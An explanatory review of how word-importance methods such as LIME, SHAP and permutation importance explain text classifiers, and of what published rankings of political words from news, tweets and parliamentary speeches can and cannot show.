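One of the texts that ELI5 made from the kidney-stone post begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". A classifier trained on whole posts had no text like this in its training data, so its output may depend on the broken grammar as well as on the missing words. If most of the clipped, ungrammatical texts in a training collection are tweets from the left, deleting almost any word from an article may move the prediction to the left, and words like "the" would then get weight for keeping the grammar intact.

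*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the same concern about the language models that now generate most AI text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into a definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful only if its scores predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of a given kind of change to the text, and if the model's training prepared it for texts changed in that way. Explanations based on deleting words fail this standard for most classifiers, even when the scores perfectly predict the effects of deletion.

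The second condition matters for anyone who wants to infer from cut texts how the classifier handles ordinary articles, but it is too strict for a researcher who only wants to know what the classifier does with the cut texts.

Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar input distorts rankings in practice. When Bastings and colleagues replaced words with BERT's mask token instead of its unknown-word token, LIME's score for the second type of rule fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on review sentences. They suggest the score fell because BERT's training for the task includes the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

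In another example, from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a model decides whether a medical case is an emergency. The model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the full text, by about 0.10 for LIME's ranking and 0.11 for Kernel SHAP's. The other words may have counted against the answer, or the model may be overconfident about fragments. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident about texts that had lost most of their words and no longer made sense to people.

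Replacing words instead of deleting them, as *LIME-LLM* does, makes the texts more natural but changes what a word's weight measures. If a language model turns "migrants" into "refugees", the weight reflects the difference between those two words. The replacement may also restore the meaning it was supposed to remove, for example if the language model fills the gap after "illegal" with "immigrants".

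Training the classifier on masked texts removes the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this approach, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing model. The problem is less serious for a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores grammar, and if that classifier is linear, LIME recovers its word contributions. With any classifier, a researcher can delete the same number of random words as a control. If deleting the top words lowers the output much more than deleting random ones, damage to the text alone does not explain the difference.

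All of this assumes an honest classifier, but a developer can also build one to mislead LIME and SHAP.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

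Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement among six methods on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both lists. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers ran LIME and Kernel SHAP until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

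Rank agreement is a strict measure, though. The lists "border, illegal, migrants, tax" and "police, border, illegal, migrants" share three of four words in the same order, but their rank agreement is zero because no word has the same rank in both. With 44 words in random order, rank agreement would average about 0.02. A rank correlation over all the words is less strict, and it was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. The methods agreed somewhat, but not enough for a reader to treat their top-ten lists as interchangeable.

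Explanation methods can give different weights because they measure different things. In "illegal migrants border", three correct calculations give three sets of weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) shows this for a simplified one-layer transformer by deriving separate formulas for its gradients, its LIME weights and its attention weights, which govern how much the network draws on each token. In one of the paper's examples, every method gave "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative, and the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

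Knowing why the methods disagree does not make their lists easier to use. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" in a film review has the highest score under one method and the lowest under LIME. A researcher who wants to know whether the classifier relies on actors' names has to decide which calculation fits that question. If a paper reports only "the most important words", its readers have to make that choice themselves. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of practitioners' responses to this problem were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that they did not know what to do.

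Explanation methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong about what a model relies on. LIME and Kernel SHAP both assign weights only to words, so they could agree about the artificial medicine classifier and both miss its rule about length. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to make explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as one signal among several checks. The explanation that the methods agree on after such training can still be wrong.

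### Words that change each other's meaning

Suppose a classifier gives a text a 0.5 probability of coming from the right. The word "socialist" lowers this to 0.2, "not" has no effect by itself, and "not socialist" raises it to 0.7. For the text "not socialist", two methods give:

| Method | not | socialist |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.50 | 0.20 |

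"Socialist" pushes the text slightly to the left according to one method and to the right according to the other. The word lowers the probability by 0.3 when it appears without "not", but neither number reflects this. Someone who reads only the Shapley values might conclude that "socialist" hardly affects the classifier's output.

The planted-token tests have the same limitation. Even when LIME correctly ranked both tokens of a two-token rule at the top, the list could not show that they worked only together or only in a certain order. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not reveal interactions between words.

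An explainer can also give weights to pairs of words, but an article with 300 different words has 44,850 pairs, and estimating the weights of most of them would take far more samples than LIME draws. ELI5 keeps the number manageable by pairing only neighbouring words, so its surrogate has no pair linking "not" to "socialist" in "not in any sense a socialist".

### A limit on what Shapley values can show

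Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Shapley values can be useless for predicting how a model responds when one feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if the weights and the base value add up to the model's output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME does not.

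A classifier that counts the word "tax" and ignores everything else might give a probability of 0.5 for no mentions and 0.7 for three. With a background of zeros, "tax" then has a Shapley value of 0.2 in an article that mentions it three times. The value would be the same whether a fourth mention raised the probability to 0.8 or lowered it to 0.6, so it cannot show the effect of adding another mention.

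The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near a given document and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls". If the test has to work for every model in the class, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the behaviour, that the test detects it. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models without the behaviour, that the test correctly finds nothing. The two add up to at most 1 for any such test, and random guessing already reaches 1, so no such test can do better than guessing.

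The theorem's assumptions limit where it applies to text classifiers. The features must be continuous or take more than a few different values, so it does not cover words that the classifier records only as present or absent. The class of models must also be flexible enough to include the counterexamples, which rules out linear models but not neural networks. The theorem also describes the worst case, and models trained in practice may behave better.

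Bilodeau and colleagues tested this last possibility on eight datasets of tables and images, with ten neural networks for each. They used explanation methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and simple gradients could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments included no text classifiers, so they don't show how often a word list would mislead.

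A related ambiguity does arise with words that are only present or absent. Here are three rules by which a classifier could add 0.3 to its output for a text that contains both "illegal" and "migrants":

| Rule | Shapley value of each word | Fall after deleting "illegal" |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.3 if both words are present | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Add 0.15 for each word | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Add 0.3 if at least one word is present | 0.15 | 0 |

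Deleting a word with a Shapley value of 0.15 can therefore have a large effect, a moderate one or none. This problem arises even with a single fixed classifier and exact Shapley values, whereas Caraker and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns rankings that have to fit many retrained models.

Treating the two words as a group removes the ambiguity. The pair has a value of 0.30 under all three rules, and deleting both words always lowers the output by 0.30. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that separate weights fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that weights for groups can succeed. However, a group's weight doesn't show whether its words have to occur together.

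### From a lead to evidence

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then querying the model directly. Doing this for a single word takes little computation. Replacing the word with each of five alternatives in 200 articles takes 1,200 runs of the classifier, including runs on the originals, while LIME needs 5,000 runs to explain one article. But nobody can test every word in a vocabulary of 10,000 this carefully, so a ranking is useful for choosing which ones to test.

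The ranking becomes evidence of what the classifier relies on when a researcher derives a prediction from it and the prediction holds on changed texts. If "communists" ranks near the top for the right-wing class, replacing it with "politicians" should lower the probability of that class. The researcher should write down the expected direction and rough size of the change in advance, test it on articles that weren't used to produce the ranking, and also replace equally common words from further down the list for comparison. If replacing "communists" lowers the probability by 0.12 on average and replacing the comparison words lowers it by 0.01, the classifier clearly responds to "communists". If both replacements lower it by 0.12, the classifier may simply be sensitive to edits.

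Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran a test of this kind with a known answer. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, after inserting one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. The insertions affected only 0.3 percent of the training set. In the test reviews they then swapped the original actor's name for one of these two, keeping the gender the same so that the sentences still read naturally:

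| Test reviews | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the name from the opposite class |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

Only the name changed, so the fall in accuracy measures how much the classifier relied on it. The result does not depend on a surrogate model or on a text with half its words missing. With names in 1 percent of the training set, the classifier got every review with the opposite name wrong.

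The most informative predictions would fail if the explanation were wrong. For the classifier that uses fragments of words, a word list and a fragment list both predict that deleting "medication" will change the output, but their predictions differ for changing it to "medicated". If the output hardly changes, the word list was wrong about the unit the classifier uses.

Replacing a high-ranked word such as "migrants" may not change the label, either because the classifier ignores the word or because "illegal" and "border" are enough for the same label. Replacing all three words together, and then each one alone, can distinguish between these explanations.

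## What have published rankings of political words shown?

Researchers have published word rankings for classifiers of news articles, essays, tweets and parliamentary speeches. Some of the top words make political sense, such as "communists" in tweets by supporters of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro, or "illegal migrant" in speeches by the Slovenian right. Many others are names of publishers or parties, routine phrases, or words related to an essay's topic.

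### Five tasks and their accuracy

Da Silva and Paraboni compared eight models on five tasks. Two tasks use English-language news. Two use 4,080 short essays in Portuguese, in which 510 volunteers each gave their opinion on eight topics, such as abortion and gun possession. The last uses Portuguese tweets by supporters and opponents of Bolsonaro.

| Task | Where the label comes from | Test texts | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Accuracy of the eight models |
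|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan or neutral news | Ratings of each article | 129 | 58% | 47–78% |
| Left or right essay | The opinion in the essay | 640 | 53% | 57–78% |
| Hyperpartisan or neutral news | The publisher | 1,000 | 51% | 53–61% |
| Left or right author | The author's own description | 534 | 58% | 53–63% |
| For or against the president | Hashtags the user had posted | 802 | 50% | 52–62% |

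(The essay rows are for the version with two classes, and assume that it leaves out the essays labelled "centre".)

The best models do well when the label describes the text itself. When the label describes the author or publisher, the best model is only 5 to 12 points more accurate than a program that gives every text the same label. On presidential stance, the best model classified 62 percent of tweets correctly, with a margin of error of about three points, so it had clearly learned something. Some of its errors come from the way the tweets were labeled. Da Silva and Paraboni sorted users by their hashtags, deleted the hashtags, and gave all of a user's political tweets the same label, whether or not a tweet said anything about the president.

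The size of the weights does not indicate this. For presidential stance, "supreme_court" has a weight of 5.826, "jair_bolsonaro" 5.709 and "communists" 5.159. For the opinions in essays, where the best model reached 78 percent, no weight in the published list exceeds 3.2.

"Damn" and an insulting name for the president are at the other end of the tweet list, which fits the two camps well. "Visit", "care" and "thinks" are also near the top, but are hard to explain. Underscores in these translated lists seem to mark single Portuguese words that need two in English, so "Jair_bolsonaro" is probably the president's Twitter name, which people type when they address him.

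### What the weights are

The size of the weights and the row for the intercept already suggest coefficients, and not the changes in score that da Silva and Paraboni describe. The essay lists contain further evidence, because they have separate columns for left and right:

| Word | Weight for left | Weight for right |
|---|---|---|
| guns | 2.388 | −2.505 |
| churches | 2.234 | −2.394 |
| alcohol | −2.029 | 1.977 |
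| black | −1.677 | 2.743 |

Permutation importance does not show which class a word favours, but in a linear classifier with three classes, a word's coefficients for left and right often have opposite signs, as they do here. With only two classes, they would normally be exact opposites. The layout also matches ELI5's tutorial on linear classifiers, which prints the largest positive coefficients at the top and the most negative at the bottom, with the intercept, labelled BIAS, sorted among them.

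Da Silva and Paraboni don't say which model the coefficients belong to, and none of their eight models has single words as features. The models use numbers from BERT or a similar network, pairs of grammatically linked words, counts of word categories, or a combination of these.

The lists seem more likely to come from a separate linear classifier that da Silva and Paraboni trained on words just for this purpose than from a local surrogate like LIME's. A surrogate also has coefficients and an intercept, but it describes one document, and few articles can contain all of "nyse", "iraq", "globalpost" and "albuquerque". If so, the accuracies above belong to other models, and nobody outside the project knows how well this classifier performed.

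### Words that go with a topic

The list for opinions in essays is strange as a description of the left and right. "Guns", "churches" and "god" are near the top for the left, while "black", "love", "marriage" and "abortion" are near the top for the right.

The labelling rule may explain these results. An essay counts as right-wing if it opposes a liberal proposal, such as legal abortion, or supports a conservative one, such as gun possession. Suppose that 70 percent of the essays about guns oppose gun possession. Those essays are labelled "left", so the word "guns" predicts "left" because it identifies the topic. Similarly, "churches" may come from essays against tax exemptions for churches, and "black" from essays against racial quotas. The coefficients would then reflect which side most volunteers took on each topic rather than which words each camp prefers. Counting the labels for each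 topic would confirm or refute this.

A few words seem to reflect arguments. "Innocent" counts against a right-wing classification, and "hideous" and "crimes" count against a left-wing one, as one would expect from essays about the death penalty.

The word weights also depend on how the same essays are labeled. When essays are labeled by the opinion they express, "alcohol" has a weight of −2.029 for the left. When they are labeled by the author's own political orientation, the weight is +0.596. Both can be correct, because someone who identifies as left-wing can write an essay whose opinion is labeled right-wing. But a reader who saw only one of the lists would have no reason to suspect that the sign depends on the labels.

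### "Mr", "ap" and "albuquerque"

Swapped labels could explain why "mr" is at the hyperpartisan end of the publisher-based list but at the neutral end of the other news list. Da Silva and Paraboni count 407 hyperpartisan and 238 neutral articles among those that people rated, but *Data for PAN at SemEval 2019 Task 4*, the description that accompanies the collection, reports 238 hyperpartisan and 407 not. If da Silva and Paraboni swapped only the headings in their table of counts, the word list is unaffected. If they swapped the labels in the data, every sign in the list is wrong, and "mr" marks hyperpartisan news in both tasks.

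As printed, "cnn", "hillary" and "women" are at the hyperpartisan end, and "donald", "muslim" and "isis" are at the neutral end. One could explain the reverse order equally well, so a list that looks sensible is very weak evidence that the ranking is right.

House style may also affect whether "mr" counts as hyperpartisan. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) found that "Mr." is distinctive of both the *New York Times* and the *Washington Times*, which have opposite political labels in its data. The word's classification may therefore depend on which publishers that use "Mr." are in the collection and how the collection labels them.

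Other words in the publisher-based list fit this explanation too. Besides "ap", the list includes "reuters", another news agency, and "globalpost", a news site. Associated Press reports usually begin with a city and the agency's initials, which may be why "albuquerque" and "california" are close to "ap". "Window", the top word for hyperpartisan news, may be left over from web-page code, where the term is common.

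The way da Silva and Paraboni divided the articles would also make such clues useful. The collection's creators made sure that no publisher in the training set occurs in the validation or test set. Da Silva and Paraboni instead split articles from the original training set at random, so the same publisher can be on both sides of the split, and a model that recognises a publisher can use this on the test articles. Even so, the best model got only 61 percent right.

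### Inserting a publisher's phrases

Chun and colleagues went beyond ranking and tested whether clues like these change a classifier's predictions. They used 27,327 American news articles, each labelled with its publisher's political leaning (left, centre or right).

To find the clues, they trained a network to recognise the publisher, which it did with 84 percent accuracy. They then removed sentences in order of their contribution to its prediction, largest first, until the probability it assigned to the correct publisher fell below 10 percent. Some of these sentences are stock phrases, such as Politico's "You can unsubscribe at any time." Others follow a template, such as "Update at" and a time in NPR articles, or have a stylistic feature, such as the double dashes at Fox News.

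They then trained six models to predict the political label, froze them, and replaced only the last layer with one that predicts the publisher:

| | Lowest of six models | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the political label | 78% | 83% | 87% |
| Accuracy for the publisher | 54% | 73% | 78% |

The models contain a lot of information about the publisher, although nobody trained them to recognise it. This alone does not show that they use it. BERT and RoBERTa had learned a great deal about style from other texts before they were trained on political labels, and the experiment does not compare them with versions that lack this training. The political label also narrows down the possible publishers.

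Chun and colleagues took sentences typical of one publisher and put each one at the start of 500 test articles with a different political label. On average, predictions changed in 62 percent of cases for BERT, 57 percent for RoBERTa, 53 percent for a model based on a graph network, and about 37 percent for the other three models.

These averages cover only the sentences that worked best, which were the top half of the stock phrases and templates and the top 5 percent of the sentences chosen for their style. They measure the effect of the strongest clues, which is larger than that of a typical clue. The sentences chosen for style may also have political content, which makes their results harder to interpret.

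The study also lacked a control sentence, so any odd opening could have caused some of the changes. But that can't be the main cause, because stock phrases and templates from *The Hill* changed only 6 to 18 percent of predictions, depending on the model, while those from Politico changed 41 to 83 percent. Chun and colleagues suggest that the models had more exposure to the Politico clues, one of which occurs in about 250 articles, while one from *The Hill* occurs in only about 50.

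A ranking based on deletion could easily miss this. Deleting "You can unsubscribe at any time" from a Politico article may not change the prediction, because the rest of the article also sounds like Politico. In the original collection, the sentence never occurs without those other clues. If a researcher inserts it into a Fox News article, the topic, the arguments and the rest of the wording stay the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the added sentence. Little or no change would also be informative, because a line about a newsletter should hardly affect a classifier that relies on the content of a long article.

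Inserting a clue into articles doesn't show how many ordinary predictions depend on it. A sentence that appears in 250 of 27,327 articles can determine the predictions for fewer than 1 percent of them. Its permutation importance could not be above 0.02, even if inserting it changed nearly every prediction.

Chun and colleagues also built a model designed to select sentences that reveal the political label but not the publisher. Stock phrases and templates changed only 2 to 6 percent of its predictions. Its accuracy was 67.6 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the six original models. The original models presumably owed some of their extra accuracy to recognising publishers, but perhaps not all of it, because, as Chun and colleagues acknowledge, some of the clues may also reflect political leaning.

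Da Silva and Paraboni's list would be easy to test in the same way. If "albuquerque" and "ap" matter because they identify a publisher, adding "ALBUQUERQUE (AP)" to the start of hyperpartisan articles should make the classifier label many of them neutral.

### Two lists for the Slovenian parliament

Party names can play the same role in classifying parliamentary speeches as agency names do in classifying news. Evkoski and Pollak (2023), in *XAI in Computational Linguistics*, studied 2,974 speeches from the Slovenian parliament between 2014 and 2020. Each speech contained at least one of 95 migration-related words and was labeled "left" or "right" according to the speaker's party.

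Their best classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM) with TF-IDF values for single words, pairs and triples, classified 91.3 percent of the speeches correctly. SloBERTa, a Slovenian BERT-type model, classified 87.7 percent correctly. It was at a disadvantage because it processes only the first 512 tokens, and more than 60 percent of the speeches are longer.

The two lists look very different. Here are some of the entries, translated for the SVM:

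| | SVM, by coefficient | SloBERTa, by most extreme SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | New Slovenia (a party), Slovenian Democratic Party, illegal, illegal migrant, to look, money | "Novi" (new), "Slovenske" (Slovenian), "premalo" (too little), "gospe" (ladies), "poglejte" (look) |
| Left | United Left (a party), refugee, border fence, worker, debate, Grims (a politician) | "predsedujoči" (presiding), "delamo" (we work), "Hvala" (thank you), "Združeni" (united), "vici" (jokes) |

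Some of the difference comes from how the texts were prepared. The SVM's input consisted of dictionary forms and excluded stop words and any word that occurred in more than 35 percent of the speeches. SloBERTa's input was raw text, mostly from the beginnings of speeches, which may be why words like "thank you" and "presiding" rank so high.

The numbers also measure different things. An SVM coefficient applies to every speech, while SloBERTa's list gives each word's most extreme SHAP value in any single speech. Evkoski and Pollak chose extremes because adding up the values favours stop words. Three stop words ("in", "or" and "not") are still on the list, perhaps because a common word has many chances to reach an extreme value. The values run from −25.40 to +30.00, so they can't be changes in probability on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are percentage points, "Novi" raised the predicted probability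 that one speech was right-wing by 30 points.

The lists have mostly party names in common. Eight of SloBERTa's 18 right-wing tokens could come from party names. "Novi", "Nove", "Sloveniji" and "Slovenije" are forms that "New Slovenia" takes in different positions in a Slovenian sentence. "Slovenske", "Slovenska" and "Slovenski" fit the Slovenian Democratic Party and the Slovenian National Party, which are both on the SVM's list. The fragment "Kr" fits "krščanski" (Christian), which is also on the SVM's list, both on its own and as part of a party name. On the left, "Združeni" is the form of "united" used in phrases like "in the United Left".

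Apart from the names, the only word the lists share is "look", which reflects how right-wing members talk more than what they think of migration. Both lists have words for discussion on the left, but not the same ones.

Evkoski and Pollak conclude that the left uses concepts such as "unity" and that the right emphasises national symbols by mentioning Slovenia. These conclusions are doubtful because "united" is part of a left-wing party's name, and all three right-wing parties have "Slovenia" or "Slovenian" in theirs. Evkoski and Pollak do note that the right mentions its own parties a lot. A researcher could check whether the party names are responsible by replacing them with a placeholder, retraining the classifier, and seeing whether "united" and "Slovenia" still rank high.

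The contrast between "refugee" on the left and "illegal migrant" on the right appears only in the SVM's list. It is good evidence about the SVM, because the coefficients are part of the model and don't depend on sampling. The SVM is also the more accurate of the two classifiers. SloBERTa may use the same words even though they are not on its list, since a word with a moderate effect in hundreds of speeches has no extreme value.

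A more serious doubt is that the phrase may come mostly from a few politicians. The 48 right-wing members gave 1,455 of the speeches, about 30 each, and Branko Grims, who strongly opposes immigration, spoke on the subject most often. If he said "illegal migrant" often enough, the SVM could have learned the phrase largely from him. Testing the classifier on members whose speeches it had never seen would show whether the phrase is typical of the right in general. Grims's name counts as evidence for the left because left-wing members talk about him.

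### When researchers remove the names

In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a Swedish BERT model to distinguish speeches by Social Democrats from speeches by Moderates, the two main parties in the Swedish parliament. They removed most references to parties and people before training, and the model classified 78 percent of the test speeches correctly.

Terms for a party's opponents are still easy to find in the lists. "Left-wing government" ranks near the top for the Moderates, and "moderate-led" and "the bourgeois", a term for the parties of the right, rank near the top for the Social Democrats. These terms help identify the speaker's party, but a reader who sees only single words can mistake them for the party's descriptions of itself.

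To make the lists, Saynova and colleagues ran LIME on 2,000 speeches, kept the ten top words for each speech that the model classified correctly, and sorted the words in two ways. These are the top five for the Moderates:

| Rank | By LIME score per occurrence | By how specialised the word is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left-wing government | expenditure area |
| 2 | poverty alleviation | budget bill |
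| 3 | benefits dependency | employment tax credit |
| 4 | of peace | unemployment insurance |
| 5 | able to work | tax increases |

The columns have no entry in common. The second column uses LIME only to choose the candidate words, then orders them with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. These embeddings turn out to separate political terms from general ones. A high rank in the second column means that a word is specialised, not that the classifier depends on it heavily. "Budget bill" is second for the Moderates and first for the Social Democrats. Saynova and colleagues think the two parties probably use it in different contexts, which a list of single words can't show.

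They also tried the procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for choosing representative examples. The explanation of the first example it chose consists mainly of words like "is", "the" and "as". The model may well use these stop words, although they reveal little about policy. Two people who read 100 of the speeches classified only 58 and 56 percent correctly, far below the model's accuracy. A plausible reason is that they looked for policies, while the model also used small differences in the frequency of common words.

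A logistic regression on single words did nearly as well, classifying 77 percent of the Swedish speeches correctly, and its coefficients can be read without LIME or sampling. Adding pairs and triples of words did not improve it. In the Slovenian study, which kept the party names, adding them raised the SVM's accuracy from 86.6 to 91.3 percent. The two studies differ in many other ways, but names of two or three words may explain part of that gain, since many of the SVM's top phrases are such names.

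In *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews* (2026), Reyes compared two BERT models trained to tell speeches by American politicians from interviews. One was trained on the original passages, and the other on the same passages with people, places, organisations, dates and amounts replaced by placeholders. Accuracy on 468 test passages fell only from 98.1 percent with the names to 97.4 percent without them, a difference of three passages.

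The SHAP results changed much more. Reyes grouped the tokens into four types: nouns made from verbs or adjectives (such as "globalization"), discourse markers (such as "however"), personal pronouns and interjections. In the model with names, the average SHAP values of all four types differed significantly between speeches and interviews. In the model without names, only the pronouns' values did. Reyes had expected a model without names to rely more on such features. Each version is a single trained model, and retraining alone can reorder the words, so some of the change may have nothing to do with names.

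The top tokens in the model without names include "contra", "ceptive", "ita", "oche" and "shi". Reyes suggests that BERT relied more on word fragments once the names were gone. But the average length of the important tokens did not change significantly, and "contra" and "ceptive" are the two halves of "contraceptive". A rare word can reach the top of such a list because it has a large SHAP value in one or two passages.

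### Comparing one speech with the whole model

In *Words of War*, Scott, Genz and colleagues (2024) found large differences between LIME and SHAP, but their comparison is weak evidence about either method. They trained several networks to recognise speeches that American presidents gave in the year before the country entered a major war (81 of 964 speeches). They then used LIME to explain a single prediction by one of the networks, and SHAP to summarise the same network over many speeches. The most important features often differed. One speech can easily differ from the average of many, so the features could also have differed if they had used SHAP both times.

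The LIME chart doesn't rank words either. Its features are "dimensions", which are positions in the list of numbers that represents a speech. To learn anything about war rhetoric from the chart, a reader would first have to trace those positions back to words.

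## Can a ranking be read as a finding about political language?

In the Slovenian study, "illegal migrant" has a coefficient that pushes the classifier's output to the right. Inferring from this that right-wing politicians favour the phrase when they speak could be wrong, even if the ranking perfectly describes how the model predicts.

### Words that neither side prefers

Suppose that half of the articles on each side mention Texas. Right-wing articles use "border" once for political reasons, and any article about Texas uses it once more because the state borders Mexico. This gives the following counts of "border":

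| | No mention of Texas | Mentions Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing article | 0 | 1 |
| Right-wing article | 1 | 2 |

An article with one "border" could come from either side. A linear classifier can solve this with the score

border − texas − 0.5

where "border" is a count and "texas" is 1 if the article mentions the state. The score is positive for every right-wing article and negative for every left-wing one. "Texas" has a coefficient of −1, so it would top the list for the left, although the left uses the word no more than the right does.

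In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call a feature a suppressor variable if it has no association with the label but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. LIME, SHAP and permutation importance can all rank suppressors highly. Such a ranking is correct about the model, since deleting "Texas" from a left-wing article does flip this classifier's label, but it is a mistake to read the list as a description of left-wing vocabulary. Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they don't measure how many of the top words in political lists are suppressors. Counting how often each side uses a given word shows whether that word is associated with the label.

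A word can also be missing from the list even though one side strongly prefers it. If "migrants" always appears with "illegal", for example, a lasso classifier may give it no weight. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish two kinds of relevance. A word is marginally relevant if its presence alone helps predict the side, and conditionally relevant if it helps once all the other words are known. "Texas" is only conditionally relevant, and "migrants" is only marginally relevant. A claim about which words a group favours concerns marginal relevance, but a classifier trained on all the words at once has little need for a word that adds nothing to the others. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a ranking can therefore be stable and still measure the wrong kind of relevance.

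A word's absence from the ranking is even less informative when the classifier is weak. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), learning about data through a model is more viable when the model makes few errors on new cases. The best of da Silva and Paraboni's models got 61 percent right when the labels came from publishers. Such a model may have missed most of what separates the two groups, or there may be little to find, and we can't tell which from its word list.

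### What the labels stand for

A ranking describes whatever difference exists between the labelled groups. If the labels come from outlets or hashtags, the ranked words may identify a publisher or a group of active users. Even a label as clear as a senator's party can stand for something else.

Sapiro-Gheiler (2018), in *Read My Lips*, trained classifiers to recognise senators' parties from their word counts in one two-year Congress, then tested them on others. A decision tree trained on the 105th Congress (1997–98), when Republicans held the Senate, gave these results:

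| Congress tested | Senate majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 104th, 106th, 108th, 109th | Republican | 76–87% |
| 107th | Changed hands | 50% |
| 110th to 113th | Democratic | 24–33% |

The tree's accuracy was only 24 percent, so it would have done much better with all its answers reversed. Sapiro-Gheiler suggests that some words switch parties when the majority changes, because "budget" is associated with the majority and "veto" with the minority. The table fits this well, since the tree seems to have learned to recognise the majority party, which happened to be Republican. A faithful explanation would still have presented the words the tree relied on as Republican. Other types of classifier were less prone to this problem. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in 42 tests of decision trees but in only 3 tests of naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence.

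Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found a similar reversal for the word "vote" in Senate speeches about judicial nominations. It was more typical of Democrats under President Clinton, when Republicans were blocking his nominees, and of Republicans under President George W. Bush, when Democrats were blocking his.

A ranking can also be ambiguous because the two sides cover different topics. Suppose that 40 percent of right-wing articles and 10 percent of left-wing articles are about immigration, and that both sides use "asylum" equally often in those articles and never use it elsewhere. Over the whole collection, the right uses "asylum" four times as often, but only because it covers immigration more, not because it discusses immigration differently. To study how each side discusses a topic, a researcher has to compare the two sides within that topic, which Monroe and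 colleagues call "a crucial prior step".

### Comparing word use directly

Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers for this purpose at all. A model that predicts party from words "gets the data generation process backwards", because senators choose words partly because of their party. Researchers also already know each senator's party, so they don't need to predict it. The alternative is to compare how often each party uses each word.

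Simple comparisons of how often each party uses a word work badly, as Monroe and colleagues show with Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's share of a word from the other's favours very common words, so "to" comes out as strongly Democratic and "the" as strongly Republican. Ratios favour rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a higher ratio than the 5.4 for forms of "baby", which seems more informative. Removing stop words would delete "her", which has political content in this debate. Setting a minimum frequency only moves the problem to the words just above the cut-off.

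Their own measure adds imaginary uses of each word to both parties' counts, calculates a log-odds ratio, and divides it by its standard error:

δ = ln[(y_R + α) / (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α)] − ln[(y_D + α) / (n_D + α₀ − y_D − α)]

variance ≈ 1/(y_R + α) + 1/(y_D + α)

z = δ / √variance

Here y_R and y_D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats use the word, and n_R and n_D are the parties' total numbers of words. α is the imaginary count for this word, and α₀ is the sum of the imaginary counts for all words. Each α is proportional to how common the word is in speeches on all topics. Statisticians call this an informative Dirichlet prior. It assumes that both parties use every word at its usual rate, and the real counts have to outweigh that assumption. With the Republicans first, a positive z means Republicans use the word relatively more often than Democrats do.

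Suppose that each party speaks 50,000 words about immigration and that α₀ is also 50,000:

| | border | April | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican uses | 300 | 6 | 2,800 |
| Democratic uses | 200 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Imaginary uses (α) | 50 | 15 | 2,500 |
| Log-odds ratio without the prior | 0.41 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| z without the prior | 4.46 | 1.66 | 2.88 |
| Log-odds ratio with the prior | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
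| z with the prior | 4.08 | 0.82 | 2.07 |

The plain log-odds ratio puts "April" far ahead, with only seven uses. Dividing by the standard error puts "border" first even without the prior. The prior then cuts the log-odds ratio for "April" to 0.27, because it adds 15 imaginary uses to each side, far more than the Democrats' one real use and the other side's six. If Democrats had never said "April", the ratio would be infinite without the prior and 0.34 with it. The prior changes the ratio for "border" little, because these speeches use the word much more than speeches in general do. It reduces the ratio for "the" more, because that word is about as frequent here as anywhere else.

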